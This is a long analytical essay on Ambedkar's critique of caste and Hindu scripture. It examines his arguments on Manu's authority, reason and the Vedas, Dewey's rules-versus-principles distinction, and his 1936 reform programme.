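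The point about roles should be taken more seriously. A parent or a judge has duties that other people lack, and few people think this unjust. If Ambedkar assumed that a good society gives everyone the same position, he would be rejecting an ethic of reciprocal duty without argument.

Ambedkar wrote that some Hindus compare the upper three varnas to guardians and the Shudra to their ward. On this view, the Shudra needs no education because a Brahmin can read for him, and no weapons because a Kshatriya will protect him. Ambedkar called the theory "simple and alluring" but objected that it was "neither fool-proof nor knave-proof", because guardians may be incompetent or may combine to exploit the ward, who has no education or weapons with which to resist. He allowed that some dependence between classes was inevitable, but held that nobody should have to depend on others for the means of protecting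 himself.

Under Manu's rules, the guardian classes supervise themselves. A defender could answer that Manu tells the king to punish anyone who neglects his duty, even the king's own father (8.335), but the king comes from one of those classes and must abide by the decisions of learned Brahmins (7.37). This lack of outside supervision should trouble even someone who thinks ranked duty is a fine ideal, and so should the use of birth to assign roles. If people ought to do the work that suits their nature, their parents' rank is a poor guide to what that work is.

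The charge of Western bias is partly true. Smith, Bergson, Laski, Mill and Beard were all European or American, and Ambedkar hardly looked for an Indian source for his standard in this work. But where an idea comes from does not settle whether it is right. The delegates at Mahad who resolved that all Hindus have the same status from birth were making a demand about their own society. In another essay in the same volume, which the People's Archive of Rural India summarises, Ambedkar held that Buddhism promises liberty, equality and fraternity. If he was right, the standard also has an Indian source.

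A milder objection is that different peoples have different moral codes and nobody is in a position to rank them. In section 25 of *Annihilation of Caste*, Ambedkar called this "the placid view of the anthropologist" and thought Hindus should not settle for it. He wanted them to ask which moralities had worked best and enabled the people who held them to flourish and grow strong. This answers the relativist, but the test is dangerous because a nation that grew strong by enslaving its neighbours might pass it, though it would fail the test of justice. *Philosophy of Hinduism* is the better statement of his view.

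The last objection, from faith, is that human ideas of justice cannot be used to judge scripture, because scripture is what makes things right or wrong. Ambedkar said only that a norm for judging religion may have to be godly but "must also be earthly", which will not persuade a believer. His remarks on the variety of religions suggest a stronger answer. Religions recommend incompatible ways of life, and anyone choosing among them needs some standard that does not come from the scripture under examination. A believer can still insist that whatever Manu commands is right by definition, but then he can't recommend the Manusmriti to others on the ground that its commands are good, because he would mean only that Manu commanded them.

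### Nietzsche's admiration for Manu

Friedrich Nietzsche, the German philosopher, admired the Manusmriti for much the same features that Ambedkar attacked. Ambedkar quoted a long passage from *The Antichrist* in which Nietzsche ranks the Manusmriti far above the Bible. Nietzsche calls it "an incomparably intellectual and superior work" and praises it because its noble classes "guard and guide the masses". Ambedkar agreed that the book sets a superior class over everyone else, and thought no code of laws was more infamous. The two men disagreed about whether ordinary people are ends in themselves, which more study of Sanskrit would not have settled. A reader who thinks they are not can approve of every verse Ambedkar cites.

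Ambedkar pushed the comparison too far when he called Nietzsche's *Thus Spake Zarathustra* "a new edition of Manu Smriti". He went on to explain that Nietzsche hoped for a new race of men who would be superior because of their worth, whereas Manu's Brahmins are superior by birth and remain so even if they lose their virtue. For that reason he considered Manu's philosophy more degraded than Nietzsche's. This distinction gives even someone who rejects equality and cares only for excellence a reason to reject Manu.

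Ankit Kawade, whose earlier essay examined Ambedkar's methods, has now written a book on Ambedkar and Nietzsche, *The Ambedkar–Nietzsche Provocations* (2026). Siddiqi, reviewing it in *'The Ambedkar–Nietzsche Provocations'* (2026), thinks it gives future scholars of caste a new perspective on Brahminism, and notes that Nietzsche knew the Manusmriti through a "dubious translation". A line Ambedkar copied from *The Antichrist* supports the criticism of the translation. In it, Nietzsche has Manu say that the body is pure above the navel and impure below it, except in a maiden, whose whole body is pure. Bühler's translation has the rule about the navel (5.132) but not the exception. The two men therefore agreed about the ranking of classes in the Manusmriti but read somewhat different versions of it.

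## The charge that scripture leaves no room for reason

A Hindu who agreed with Ambedkar about justice might still feel he had no right to judge scripture by it. Ambedkar addressed this difficulty in section 22 of *Annihilation of Caste*, where he asked, "Is a Hindu free to follow his reason?" He answered no, drawing most of his evidence from what Manu wrote about the sources of dharma.

### The sources of dharma and the rules for conflict

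Manu 2.12 lists four sources of dharma: the Veda, smriti, *sadachara* (good custom) and what pleases oneself. Ambedkar quoted the verse but counted only the first three, and concluded that a Hindu must follow the Veda, smriti or custom and nothing else.

In the preceding verse Manu deals with scoffers. Virtuous people must cast out any twice-born man who relies on logic to treat the Veda and smriti with contempt, because he is an atheist (2.11). Ambedkar took this to condemn any use of reason in interpreting scripture. He then looked at what happens when texts disagree, which is where one might expect reason to get its chance:

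- If two Vedic texts conflict, both are valid and a Hindu may follow either (2.14).
- If smriti conflicts with the Veda, the Veda prevails. Ambedkar cited 12.95, where Manu says that traditions not based on the Veda bring no reward after death.
- If two smritis conflict, the Manusmriti prevails, according to a verse attributed to Brihaspati.

None of these rules involves asking which text is more reasonable, and Ambedkar was right about that. He argued in *Philosophy of Hinduism* that the second rule later weakened, but even if it did, a person allowed to follow either text does not need a reason for the choice. Where scripture does not address a question, Manu gives legal force to whatever learned Brahmins declare (12.108). Since the Vedas and smritis do address caste, Ambedkar concluded that an appeal to reason could have no effect on a Hindu who accepted them.

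Some of Ambedkar's other quotations are doubtful. He told Gandhi that he had taken them all from the nationalist leader B. G. Tilak and was no authority on whether they were authentic. The translator Bibek Debroy, whose comments appear in the notes to the online text, could not trace one of the verses on custom. Another, which forbids people to argue against Manu's law or the Vedas, is missing from the critical edition of the Mahabharata. The Brihaspati verse is an addition at the end of a chapter. But verses 2.11 and 2.14, on which most of his argument depends, are in the Manusmriti.

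Ambedkar also denied that *sadachara*, or good custom, left room for reform. If the word meant the conduct of good people, Hindus could follow Ramanuja and Kabir, whom he named among those who had worked against caste. But he said it means "ancient custom, good or bad", and cited a verse that defines it as whatever practice has come down among all the varnas of any country. Manu's own version (2.18) is narrower. He describes the custom of one region of north India that he considers holy, and he does not approve of bad customs from anywhere. But he also defines good conduct as custom "handed down in regular succession", which would not support following a saint who broke with ancestral custom.

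Ambedkar also quoted a maxim against imitating the gods, and read it as forbidding Hindus to copy even the gods' good deeds. The maxim does not mention good deeds. The gods of Hindu myth also deceive people and commit adultery, so whoever coined the maxim more likely wanted to stop people from using the gods' behavior to excuse their own.

### Penance and the railway traveller

Ambedkar thought that modern travel should have made Hindus question caste, regardless of what Manu said, because a man who cannot keep caste all the time has reason to ask why he keeps it at all. Drawing on Dewey's definition of reflective thought, he held that people seldom examine the grounds of a belief until they face a dilemma or crisis, and travel should have been such a crisis. Yet the thousands of Hindus who broke caste rules on trains and abroad went back to observing them "without raising any question".

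Ambedkar wrote that *prayaschitta*, or penance, had given caste "a perpetual lease on life". The shastras direct a Hindu to maintain caste as far as possible and to do penance when he cannot. A traveller who breaks caste on a journey and performs the rite when he comes home accepts that the rule was valid and that he broke it. The rite restores his good standing, so he never has to choose between the rule and the journey. On Ambedkar's theory, a harsher law that expelled every such traveller permanently would have done more to make people doubt it.

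Ambedkar found the same pattern in Eknath, a saint whom a film of the time portrayed as a hero for touching untouchables and dining with them. According to Ambedkar, Eknath still believed that this contact polluted him, but he was willing to do it because he thought a bath in the Ganges would wash the pollution away.

This argument is plausible and among the most original in the speech, but Ambedkar gave no evidence that travellers performed the penances. His reply to Gandhi suggests another explanation. In it he described Brahmins who broke caste every day, and remarked that far more of them sold shoes than served as priests. He thought they still defended caste because they feared losing their power over the masses, and he did not mention penance. If he was right about them, self-interest can also keep people from drawing the obvious conclusion from their own behaviour.

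### An infallible book without an author

*Riddles in Hinduism* deals with the belief behind all these rules, that the Vedas cannot be wrong. Ambedkar began with the English historian Henry Buckle, who had argued that people must doubt before they will inquire, and inquire before they can learn anything new. Ambedkar wrote that the dogma of Vedic infallibility had left Hindus no room for doubt. The dogma depends on the claim that the Vedas are *apaurusheya*, or not composed by any person, and therefore free from human failings.

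Ambedkar read the Vedas as historical documents, mostly in translations collected by the Scottish Sanskritist John Muir. Poets in the Rigveda say they made the hymns. One asks a god to accept "our newest hymn", and others distinguish the old seers from the modern ones. Ancient indexes to the Rigveda name the composer of each hymn. Ambedkar also counted eleven explanations in Hindu scripture of where the Vedas came from, including time, the breath of Brahma and the hair of the god Prajapati's beard. Kawade sees a political purpose in this reading. Defenders of Hinduism called it *sanatan*, eternal, and if Ambedkar could show that it had changed radically in the past, nobody could rule out radical change in the future.

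Ambedkar argued less successfully that the Veda's infallibility was a late doctrine. He used the Dharmasutras, law manuals older than the Manusmriti. Baudhayana's manual lists as authorities the Veda, tradition, the practice of learned men and, failing those, an assembly of at least ten. Ambedkar inferred that the Veda had not always been the sole infallible authority, but a book can be one authority among several and still be infallible. He also claimed that Apastamba, the author of another manual, gave the Veda no authority, although he had just quoted Apastamba as saying that those who know the law have "the Vedas alone" as their authority. The chapter breaks off where Ambedkar meant to add another quotation, so he may have had better evidence.

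The fullest defence of an authorless Veda comes from Mimamsa, the school of Vedic interpretation whose founding text is by Jaimini. Its followers argue that sound is eternal and that speakers only make it audible. They point out that if someone says "cow" ten times, listeners say he has spoken one word ten times, not ten words. They conclude that words are eternal, that the Vedas are therefore eternal too, and that nobody composed them, not even God. Ambedkar asked, "Can there be anything more absurd?" He then suggested that the Brahmins needed the doctrine because the Vedas made them lords of all.

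Ambedkar could have refuted the argument instead of guessing at a motive, since people can profit from a true doctrine. If eternal words made a text eternal, every play would be eternal too. Medhatithi gives a different argument in his comment on Manu 12.105, in Jha's translation. He says the Veda has no author because no work of its kind has ever been found to have one. But Mimamsa followers consider the Veda the only work of its kind, so Medhatithi assumes what he needs to prove. The best evidence against the doctrine is still the hymns in which the poets describe their own work. Ambedkar's account of Jaimini also needs caution, because part of what he attributes to Jaimini mentions the *Malati Madhava*, a play written many centuries later.

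Other Hindu schools disagreed with Mimamsa. Nyaya, the school of logic, held that the Veda, like a good medical treatise, has authority because a trustworthy author composed it. Nyaya's founder also recorded the objections of people who rejected the Veda, such as that couples sacrifice for a son and do not get one. Jaimini recorded the complaint that the Veda contains nonsense about an old ox in a blanket and slippers singing benedictions. Ambedkar credited both men for recording these objections and used them in his own attack on scripture. But the objections also weaken his charge, because thinkers who answer their critics in writing are reasoning about whether to accept scripture.

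### What the commentators did with reason

Manu makes room for reason in two verses that Ambedkar left out of section 22. He says that anyone who wants to understand dharma correctly must know perception, inference and scripture (12.105), and that only a person who examines the teaching on dharma with reasoning that does not contradict the Veda really knows it (12.106). Brihaspati, whom Ambedkar had cited for the supremacy of the Manusmriti, is also credited with a verse against deciding a case on the words of the shastras alone, because an inquiry without reasoning destroys dharma. These verses make it hard to accept Ambedkar's reading of 2.11, where Manu condemns people who use logic to scorn scripture but does not forbid using logic to understand it.

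Medhatithi says that people should learn inference properly so that they do not wrongly infer that the Veda has an author. His example for 12.106, in the Sanskrit text of Olivelle's *Manusmriti with Manubhashya* (2021), is a formula for offering grain to Agni, the god of fire. If a priest borrows the formula for a rite to the sun, the name "Agni" no longer fits, and he has to work out that he should replace it. The priest is reasoning, but this kind of reasoning could hardly lead anyone to reject a rule.

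Mimamsa gave the commentators a method for larger problems. They separated injunctions, which tell people to do something, from passages that only praise or describe. They tried not to read one sentence as if it were two. When two Vedic injunctions conflicted, they treated them as alternatives, so a man could pour his offering either before sunrise or after it. They preferred the Veda to smriti on grounds of evidence. In Jha's translation of his comment on 2.6, Medhatithi explains that a smriti rule has authority because it is presumably based on some Vedic text. If a known Vedic passage already covers the matter, there is no need to presume another.

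They applied such methods to hard cases. Lubin (2023) examines one in which a rule allows a Brahmin to be killed for the worst crimes, while other rules demand penance from anyone who kills a Brahmin. They treated this conflict as a question of how dharmashastra relates to the literature on statecraft, and gave dharmashastra priority. In his debate on corporal punishment, Medhatithi compares several solutions and selects one. *Getting into the mind of Medhatithi* describes his arguments there as extremely sophisticated. Ambedkar's statement that the shastras "deny any part to reason" is therefore false as it stands.

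The fourth source of dharma, what pleases oneself, looks more like an independent conscience, but Manu gives a similar list in 2.6, where Jha's translation specifies the satisfaction of good men learned in the Veda. A man with that education would probably have been pleased by what the Veda had taught him to approve. Davis (2022), in *'conscience'*, a message to an Indian studies mailing list, mentions his essay on Hindu law, "Conscience is Tradition". A Shudra could not have been learned in the Veda, so his satisfaction would not have counted.

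### Interpreting a rule and deciding whether to obey it

People can reason about what a text means and about whether to obey it. Medhatithi was very good at interpretation, but he treated the question of whether to obey the Veda as settled. He held that its authority had been "ascertained after due consideration" and that "one should never doubt" it. He accepted that the Veda's authority had once been open to consideration, but people were not to reopen the matter each time they disliked a command.

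Medhatithi's comment on the word "Veda" shows the difference. He decides that the word applies to each sentence in the collection as well as to the whole, so, he notes, a Shudra who pronounces a single sentence has his tongue cut out. He reasons carefully about how much a Shudra must recite to incur this punishment, but does not ask whether anybody should be punished this way for reciting.

Ambedkar claimed that scripture left Hindus no room to reason about what its rules meant or whether they were right, but his argument depends only on the second claim. He complained that a reformer could not persuade Hindus to give up caste by showing them that it was irrational or unjust. Skill in interpretation does not answer that complaint if the interpreter may never conclude that a clear rule is wrong.

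A defender could point out that judges everywhere work this way, interpreting statutes and not refusing to apply the ones they dislike. But citizens can ask a legislature to repeal a bad statute, and there is no legislature to ask when nobody made the text. This is why the chapters on the authorless Veda matter to Ambedkar's case.

The better reply is that interpreters can change a law without admitting it. Medhatithi opens his discussion of 2.6 with an imagined opponent who says that a practice has no authority if it arose from a motive such as greed. Medhatithi does not seem to dispute this, and a bold interpreter might have used it against rules that enriched Brahmins. Medhatithi also says that the smriti rules on lawsuits rest on logic, not on the Veda, which makes them easier to revise. Later jurists went further and listed practices that older texts allowed but that Hindus must avoid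 in the present age of the world. Ambedkar called this the art of "suspending the operation of Sin without calling it Sin" in the title of one of his riddles.

So the tradition could drop rules, but dropping rank in the same way would have been much harder. Interpreters had most freedom where texts were unclear or in conflict, and the law books largely agree that birth fixes rank. The interpreters also came from the ranks that the rules favoured. Ambedkar's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. A Hindu who accepted Manu's rules about authority could argue over what the caste laws required, but he could not reject them just because they were unjust.

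### Why a better reading would not be enough

Many Hindu reformers argued that the shastras, read properly, do not support caste as people practise it. Ambedkar dismissed this argument in section 20 of *Annihilation of Caste*: "What matters is how the Shastras have been understood by the people."

Gandhi argued in his review that much of the smritis could not be the word of God, because people should accept something as God's word only if they can test it by reason or experience it spiritually. He trusted saints more than scholars to interpret the rest. Gandhi was a Hindu who put reason above the text, and he claimed "ample warrant in Hindu tradition" for doing so. This counts against any claim that Hindus were unable to judge their scriptures.

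Ambedkar replied that most Hindus could not read the shastras and did not distinguish genuine verses from interpolations. They believed what others had told them, that religion required caste and untouchability. He also said that none of the saints had ever attacked the caste system, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier praise of Ramanuja and Kabir in section 22. Whatever the saints had taught, he argued, people had learned that a saint might break caste but an ordinary man must not, so they treated saints as men "to honour but not to follow".

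This reply creates a difficulty for Ambedkar, because if most Hindus did not know the texts, Manu's rules about logic and conflicting scriptures could affect them only through the Brahmins who told them what scripture required.

But Ambedkar also had a reason to distrust reinterpretation that would hold however many people had read Manu. He told reformers to deny the authority of the shastras, as the Buddha and Guru Nanak, the founder of Sikhism, had done. A reformer who persuades a village that the shastras permit marriage between castes also confirms the village's belief that such marriages need scriptural approval, and the next pandit may read the texts differently.

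## Rules and principles in religion

Ambedkar's advice to deny the authority of the shastras sounded to many Hindus like a call to abolish religion. When his hosts in Lahore objected to his talk of destroying Hindu religion, he replied that he had "taken great pains to explain" what he meant. He gave that explanation in section 23 of *Annihilation of Caste*, where he distinguished a religion of rules from a religion of principles and proposed to destroy only the religion of rules.

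### Acting by rule and acting on principle

For Ambedkar, a rule is a prescribed, habitual way of acting that fixes exactly what a person is to do. He compared rules to cooking recipes. A principle, such as justice, is a method of judging, "a main heading" under which a person considers what he wants and intends to do. It does not fix any particular act. Manu's fine of 50 panas for a Brahmin who insults a Kshatriya is a rule. A judge guided only by the principle of justice would have to find out what the Brahmin said, what harm it did and what would put it right.

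Stroud points out in *Ambedkar’s pragmatism drew heavily on the 1908 ‘Ethics’* that Ambedkar used the distinction between rules and principles again in his last book, *The Buddha and His Dhamma*. Ambedkar concluded there that the Buddha meant *ahimsa*, or not harming, as a principle rather than a rule, and he put it as "Love all so that you may not wish to kill any." Someone who accepts this principle has to work out what love requires, whereas a rule against killing would decide in advance what to do.

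The distinction mattered to Ambedkar because of what he thought a religious act was. It may turn out to be incorrect, he wrote, "but must at least be a responsible act". Someone who acts on a principle has thought about what he is doing, so his act is "conscious and responsible" even if the principle is wrong. Someone who follows a rule may do the right thing, but he does it mechanically. The argument has four steps:

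1. A religious act has to be a responsible act.
2. An act is responsible only if the person has judged for himself that it is right.
3. A person who merely follows a rule has not judged.
4. A religion must therefore consist mainly of principles.

By "responsible," Ambedkar meant that a person has thought an act through and can answer for it. People who follow bad rules are still responsible in the ordinary sense, so the villagers who shut the Balais out of the wells can still be blamed.

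Ambedkar did not argue for the first step, that responsibility is "the essence of a truly religious act", and many religious people would disagree with it. A Mimamsa ritualist wants the priest to perform the sacrifice correctly, and may not care whether he has reflected on it. Others regard obedience itself as a religious virtue. Ambedkar also wavered on whether religion can include rules. He wrote that it must "mainly" be a matter of principles, which leaves room for some rules and is easier to defend, and then that it cannot be a matter of rules at all.

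### Jaimini's definition of dharma

Ambedkar then asked whether Hinduism was a set of principles or a code of rules. He answered that the religion of the Vedas and smritis was a mass of regulations about sacrifice, society, politics and hygiene, "all mixed up". He supported this by noting that *dharma* in the Vedas usually means "religious ordinances or rites", and that Jaimini, the founder of Mimamsa, defined it as "a desirable goal or result that is indicated by injunctive (Vedic) passages". On Jaimini's definition, an act is not dharma unless a Vedic command supports it, however much good it does.

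Both English phrases also appear in *Meaning of Dharma*, a chapter of P. V. Kane's *History of Dharmasastra*, whose first volume came out in 1930. Ambedkar probably took them from Kane. The chapter gives Ambedkar a good deal of support, since Kane concludes that *dharma* came chiefly to mean a man's privileges, duties and obligations as a member of the Aryan community, a member of a caste and a person at a particular stage of life.

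But Kane also lists definitions that Ambedkar left out. The Vaisheshika school defined dharma as whatever leads to happiness and final beatitude, with no mention of commands. Manu himself describes it as what learned and moral people who are free from hatred and partiality practise and accept in their hearts (2.1). A saying in the Mahabharata makes ahimsa the highest dharma, though Kane considers such sayings one-sided. He adds that "rites" does not fit the context in a few Vedic hymns, where dharma seems to mean fixed principles or rules of conduct.

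Ambedkar therefore chose the definition that suited him best. The choice was defensible for a critic of the law books, since their commentators learned their methods of interpretation from Jaimini's school. A more serious problem is that Jaimini may have been defining something narrower than morality. According to Surendranath Dasgupta's *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 4*, the school's main commentators, Shabara and Kumarila, took his "dharma" to mean the Vedic sacrifices that lead to heaven and similar rewards, which has little bearing on rules such as whom a man may marry.

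Jaimini partly closed this gap. In *Introduction*, another chapter of his history, Kane explains that Jaimini considered whether people must also obey commands found only in smriti, such as those to make certain offerings to ancestors, build a tank, or set up a stand with free water for travellers. Jaimini decided that these commands had authority because they apply to the same people as the Vedic ones. A rule in a law book could then bind a Hindu much as an order to sacrifice did. So the definition fits dharmashastra fairly well, but Ambedkar could not use it to describe everything that Hindus have called dharma.

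Ambedkar's argument rested on more than the definition. He wrote that universal spiritual principles were not to be found in the Vedas and smritis, and that even if they were, they did not form "the governing part of a Hindu's life". Gandhi thought such principles were the essence of Hinduism. In a passage of the debate reprinted by Vidya Bhushan Rawat, he identified this essence as one God as Truth and ahimsa as "the law of the human family". Because of Ambedkar's second claim, Gandhi could not refute him just by quoting a text that stated such a principle. He would also have had to show that Hindus followed it when it conflicted with a caste rule.

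### Why Ambedkar wanted to call it law

Ambedkar concluded that what Hindus called religion was "really Law, or at best legalized class-ethics". He insisted on the word "law" because, he argued, people do not expect a religion to change but know that a law can be changed. Once Hindus realised they had been obeying an old legal code, reformers could urge them to amend or abolish it.

A learned Brahmin could reply that Ambedkar was forcing a foreign distinction on Hinduism. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology quotes Robert Lingat, a historian of Hindu law, who thought dharma hard to define because it "disowns – or transcends – distinctions" that outsiders consider essential. On this view the Manusmriti is both law and religion, and human beings cannot amend a sacred law. Calling it "law" will therefore not persuade anyone who is sure the creator laid it down that it can be changed.

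Treating Manu's rules as law rather than religion might have helped Hindus who already had doubts, including the reformers for whom Ambedkar wrote *Annihilation of Caste*, because they could then repeal the rules without feeling that they had given up religion. It was also plausible that Hindus would discuss caste in legal terms, since the caste Hindus who went to court over the tank at Mahad had relied on claims of property and custom.

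### What Ambedkar took from Dewey

Ambedkar took the distinction between rules and principles, and much of its wording, from *Ethics* (1908), a textbook by the philosophers John Dewey and James Hayden Tufts. Dewey wrote the part on moral theory. Stroud examined Ambedkar's copy, which has marks on 110 pages, and found two grey lines in the margin beside the sentences that define rules and principles. The copy bears the name of K. A. Keluskar, a teacher and reformer who had helped Ambedkar since his schooldays. Stroud guesses that Keluskar gave it to Ambedkar in the late 1920s or early 1930s, because the book's influence is hard to find in Ambedkar's earlier work.

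Ambedkar did not name Dewey in section 23, although he called him "my teacher" two sections later. A few phrases show how closely he followed the book and where he departed from it.

| Dewey in 1908 | Ambedkar in 1936 |
|---|---|
| "Rules are practical; they are habitual ways of doing things." | "Rules are practical; they are habitual ways of doing things according to prescription." |
| "A moral principle, such as that of chastity, of justice, of the golden rule" | "A principle, such as that of justice" |
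| "Probably the worst evil of this moral system" | "The first evil of such a code of ordinances" |

Dewey's rules could be mere customs, but Ambedkar's addition, "according to prescription", implies that somebody laid them down, which suits a law book better. Dewey was also writing about moral codes in general, whereas Ambedkar turned the argument against one body of scripture and one social system. Dewey took his examples from the Ten Commandments, the Pharisees and the Puritans, and he was arguing with philosophers who wanted rules that would settle every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* explains that he thought traditional morality too "hidebound and unreflective" to deal with the problems of a changing society.

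The most revealing change is in the last row. Dewey thought the worst evil of fixed rules was that they deprive moral life of freedom and spontaneity, and reduce conscientious people to "anxious and servile conformity". Ambedkar copied the sentence almost word for word but called this only the first evil. For him the worst was that the laws must stay the same for ever, which made permanent the injustice of having different laws for different classes. Dewey was concerned about what a code does to the people who try hard to obey it, while Ambedkar was more concerned about the people it ranks lowest, such as a Shudra facing hot oil for lecturing a Brahmin.

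Dewey had also warned that a morality of fixed rules makes people think about conduct as lawyers do, in terms of blame and punishment. Ambedkar turned this criticism into a strategy, because people who see that a rule is a law may be willing to repeal it.

Dewey and Ambedkar also differed about principles. Dewey thought people build them up from experience and use them as tools for examining a situation. Spector (2007), in *Dewey and Dancy and the Moral Authority of Rules*, describes Dewey's principles as "merely advisory". Ambedkar wanted spiritual principles that were "truly universal" and suited to all countries and times. This was consistent with his objection to eternal laws, because a permanent principle can still leave people free to decide what to do in new circumstances. He also needed something firmer than advice, because if equality is just one thing to consider, a caste Hindu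 can decide against it.

Dewey's passage does not contain the contrast between a mechanical right act and a responsible wrong one. Ambedkar underlined another sentence in the *Ethics* that makes choosing the good "freely" part of complete morality, and he may have developed the contrast from it.

### Good rules and bad principles

Jaimini's example of free water for travellers is a good rule and a useful test of Ambedkar's distinction between rules and principles. A man who sets up a water stand because smriti commands it relieves as much thirst as a man who does it out of sympathy. Ambedkar would call the first man's act mechanical, but that might reasonably not matter to the traveller.

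If a Mahar boy unexpectedly came to the water stand, as thirsty as Ambedkar had been at school, a man who gives water because people get thirsty would have a reason to serve him, while a man who was only following the rule would have to find out whether it covered Mahars. Thought therefore has practical value even where the rule is good. But this argument values thought because it leads to better acts, and Ambedkar had made the stronger claim that an act without thought is not truly religious. He also overlooked people who have worked out why a rule is good and then follow it by habit, who could still answer for their acts.

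Rules that work better than anyone's judgement are a harder case for Ambedkar. Spector gives the example of building codes, which he admits can be arbitrary and discourage architects from thinking for themselves. But an earthquake or a fire may come decades after the architect has finished, and the occupants and rescue crews will then depend on conventions they already know. An architect who ignored the code would probably not make the building safer, even by adding extra exits or stronger joints, because later users would not know how to take advantage of them.

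Weak people have another reason to want rules, because the person judging may be the one they need protection from. The Balais had to work for whatever a Hindu chose to pay, and a fixed wage would have served them better than their employers' sense of justice. Ambedkar recognized this problem when he complained that the guardian theory of varna gave a Shudra no safeguard against a bad guardian, since such a safeguard usually has to be a rule.

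Ambedkar's distinction between rules and principles can survive this case because he applied it to religion, not to law. A wage law works if the employer pays, whatever his motive, and a legislature can amend it if it stops working. Ambedkar objected to rules that people could not amend because they took them for religion. But he should have said more clearly that a society of people acting on principle would still need many rules.

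A principle can itself be unequal, such as "to each according to birth". This fits Ambedkar's definition of a principle because it does not specify what fine to impose, but a judge could use it as a guide for considering every case, and it could apply in all countries and at all times. Manu's scales of fines, interest and penances look very much like applications of it. Someone who discarded all these rules but kept the principle could work out a similar set again, and would be acting consciously and responsibly in Ambedkar's sense.

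The Arya Samaj, a Hindu reform movement, supported a less extreme principle of rank. It wanted to replace the thousands of castes with four varnas based on worth. Ambedkar rejected the plan in sections 15 to 17 of *Annihilation of Caste* for three reasons, none of which was that it was a set of rules. He argued that the old names would keep the old ranking alive in people's minds. He thought individuals too varied to fit into four classes, and he made the same objection to the classes in Plato's *Republic*. He also believed that people would stay in their classes only if the state punished those who left. His example was the story in the Ramayana in which King Rama kills Shambuka, a Shudra who, as Ambedkar tells it, wanted to be a Brahmin. If he was right about punishment, a society that starts from a principle of rank will soon need harsh rules to maintain it.

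Ambedkar's religion of principles rules out caste only if equality is one of the principles. A principle of justice is not enough. Dewey remarked that everyone favours justice in the abstract, and Plato thought a city was just when each class did its own work.

Being rule-bound and being unequal are therefore separate faults. A sect that made all its members fast on the same days, whatever their birth, would be rule-bound but would treat them equally. People who thoughtfully applied the principle "to each according to birth" would treat others unequally without being rule-bound. Ambedkar needed both charges, because being rule-bound would make the law books no worse than the strict codes of the Puritans. If he had objected only to their inequality, reformers could have made the fines equal and left Manu's authority alone, and Hindus would still have had no right to object to the next unjust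 command.

### The programme of 1936

Ambedkar did not want Hindus to live without religion. In section 24 he agreed with the British politician Edmund Burke that true religion is the foundation of society, and he proposed five reforms:

1. Hinduism should have one standard book that all Hindus accept. The Vedas, Shastras and Puranas should lose their authority by law, and the state should penalise anyone who preaches their doctrines.
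2. Hindus should preferably abolish the priesthood. If they cannot, any Hindu should be able to become a priest by passing a state examination and obtaining a *sanad*, or licence.
3. A ceremony performed by an unlicensed priest should have no legal validity, and performing one should be an offence.
4. Priests should be servants of the state, which could discipline them over their morals, beliefs and worship.
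5. The law should limit the number of priests to what the state requires, as it did for the Indian Civil Service.

Ambedkar insisted that there was "nothing revolutionary in this" plan. Engineers, doctors and lawyers had to prove their competence and obey a professional code, but a Hindu priest only had to be born into the right caste. He thought even the Arya Samaj should welcome the plan, since it applied their own doctrine of worth to the priesthood.

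The list is surprising because Ambedkar had just condemned a religion of rules. The first item would penalise the preaching of "any doctrine, religious or social" in the old books. Taken literally, it could punish a priest for teaching Manu's common duty to tell the truth. The fourth would let officials supervise what priests believe, and in 1936 those officials served a British government. Ambedkar had even underlined a sentence in his copy of the *Ethics* that praises liberty of thought and expression as the best way to combine peace with progress.

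The best reply is that the programme consists of laws, openly presented as laws, and that most of them regulate the priesthood rather than tell worshippers how to live. Requiring a priest to pass an examination does not make his congregation less able to judge right and wrong for itself. Dewey did not want people to discard all their rules either, and wrote in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) that the sensible course is to "revise, adapt, expand and alter them". A legislature can revise a licensing law in this way, but a Hindu who believes Manu's laws are eternal cannot revise them.

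This is a good defence of the examinations, the licences and the end of hereditary priesthood. It fails for the penalties on preaching and the control of belief, because they would take away the freedom of judgement that a religion of principles needs. The comparison with other professions does not justify these measures either, since a state can test whether an engineer knows how to build a bridge without supervising his religious opinions. Ambedkar could have defended a narrower ban. A priest who preaches that untouchables pollute a well encourages villagers to drive them away from it, and a government may have good reason to stop him, but that would not justify banning every doctrine in the Vedas.

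A different weakness of the single standard book is that later generations might treat it as their ancestors had treated the Manusmriti. Ambedkar required that all Hindus accept the book, much as the delegates at Mahad had required consent to law, but he did not explain who would write it or how it could be revised. When he later organised his own Buddhist movement, he did not rely on principles alone but gave his converts twenty-two vows.

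Ambedkar cared more about doctrine than about the programme. He told Hindus that, whether or not they adopted the programme, they must give their religion a new doctrinal basis consistent with liberty, equality and fraternity. He had heard that they could draw such principles from the Upanishads, the philosophical texts of the Vedas, and so might not need to borrow them from abroad. He said he was no authority on the subject and could not tell whether this was possible without "a considerable scraping and chipping".

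## Universal duties and the unity of all selves

In 1936 Ambedkar could not say whether Hindus could draw equality from the Upanishads without "a complete remoulding". Many Hindus would reply that the best of their tradition already teaches what he wanted. They can point to common dharma, the duties that everyone owes. Brhat's *The Foundation of Dharma*, a modern essay in its defence, describes these duties as principles that "transcend social categories" and cites a classical verse listing six of them, including not harming, truthfulness and purity. They can also point to the Upanishads' teaching that a single reality, *brahman*, is present in every self. If a Brahmin and a Dalit are fundamentally the same being, it is hard to see how one could be born above the other.

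Brahman is neither the god Brahma nor the Brahmins, who are priests, but Ambedkar usually spelled it "Brahma".

### What Ambedkar granted

Ambedkar discussed brahman in the twenty-second chapter of *Riddles in Hinduism*, which starts with democracy. He argued that elections cannot make a country democratic if its people put their own class first, because they will get "a Government by a class for a class". He also argued that only fellow-feeling, not law, can keep liberty and equality alive, and he preferred the Buddha's word for it, *maitri*, to the French "fraternity". He thought fellow-feeling came from religion, and that democracy had not grown in India because Hinduism taught people to keep apart.

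He then conceded that Hindu thinkers had produced an idea with more potential for social democracy than fraternity itself. He called it "Brahmaism", a word he took from the Sanskrit scholar Hopkins, and summed it up in three sayings from the Upanishads: "All this is brahman", "I am brahman" and "Thou art that". He distinguished it from Vedanta, which he described as treating the world as unreal, and from Brahmanism, by which he meant belief in the four varnas, the infallible Vedas and salvation through sacrifice.

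Some critics thought it arrogant to say "I am brahman". Ambedkar answered that "Thou art that" gives everyone else the same standing, and that people who have learned to feel inferior need some such assertion of their worth. Others objected that nobody can know brahman. He conceded that this might be true but said the doctrine would still have social implications, because if everyone is part of brahman, then everyone is equal and must have the same liberty.

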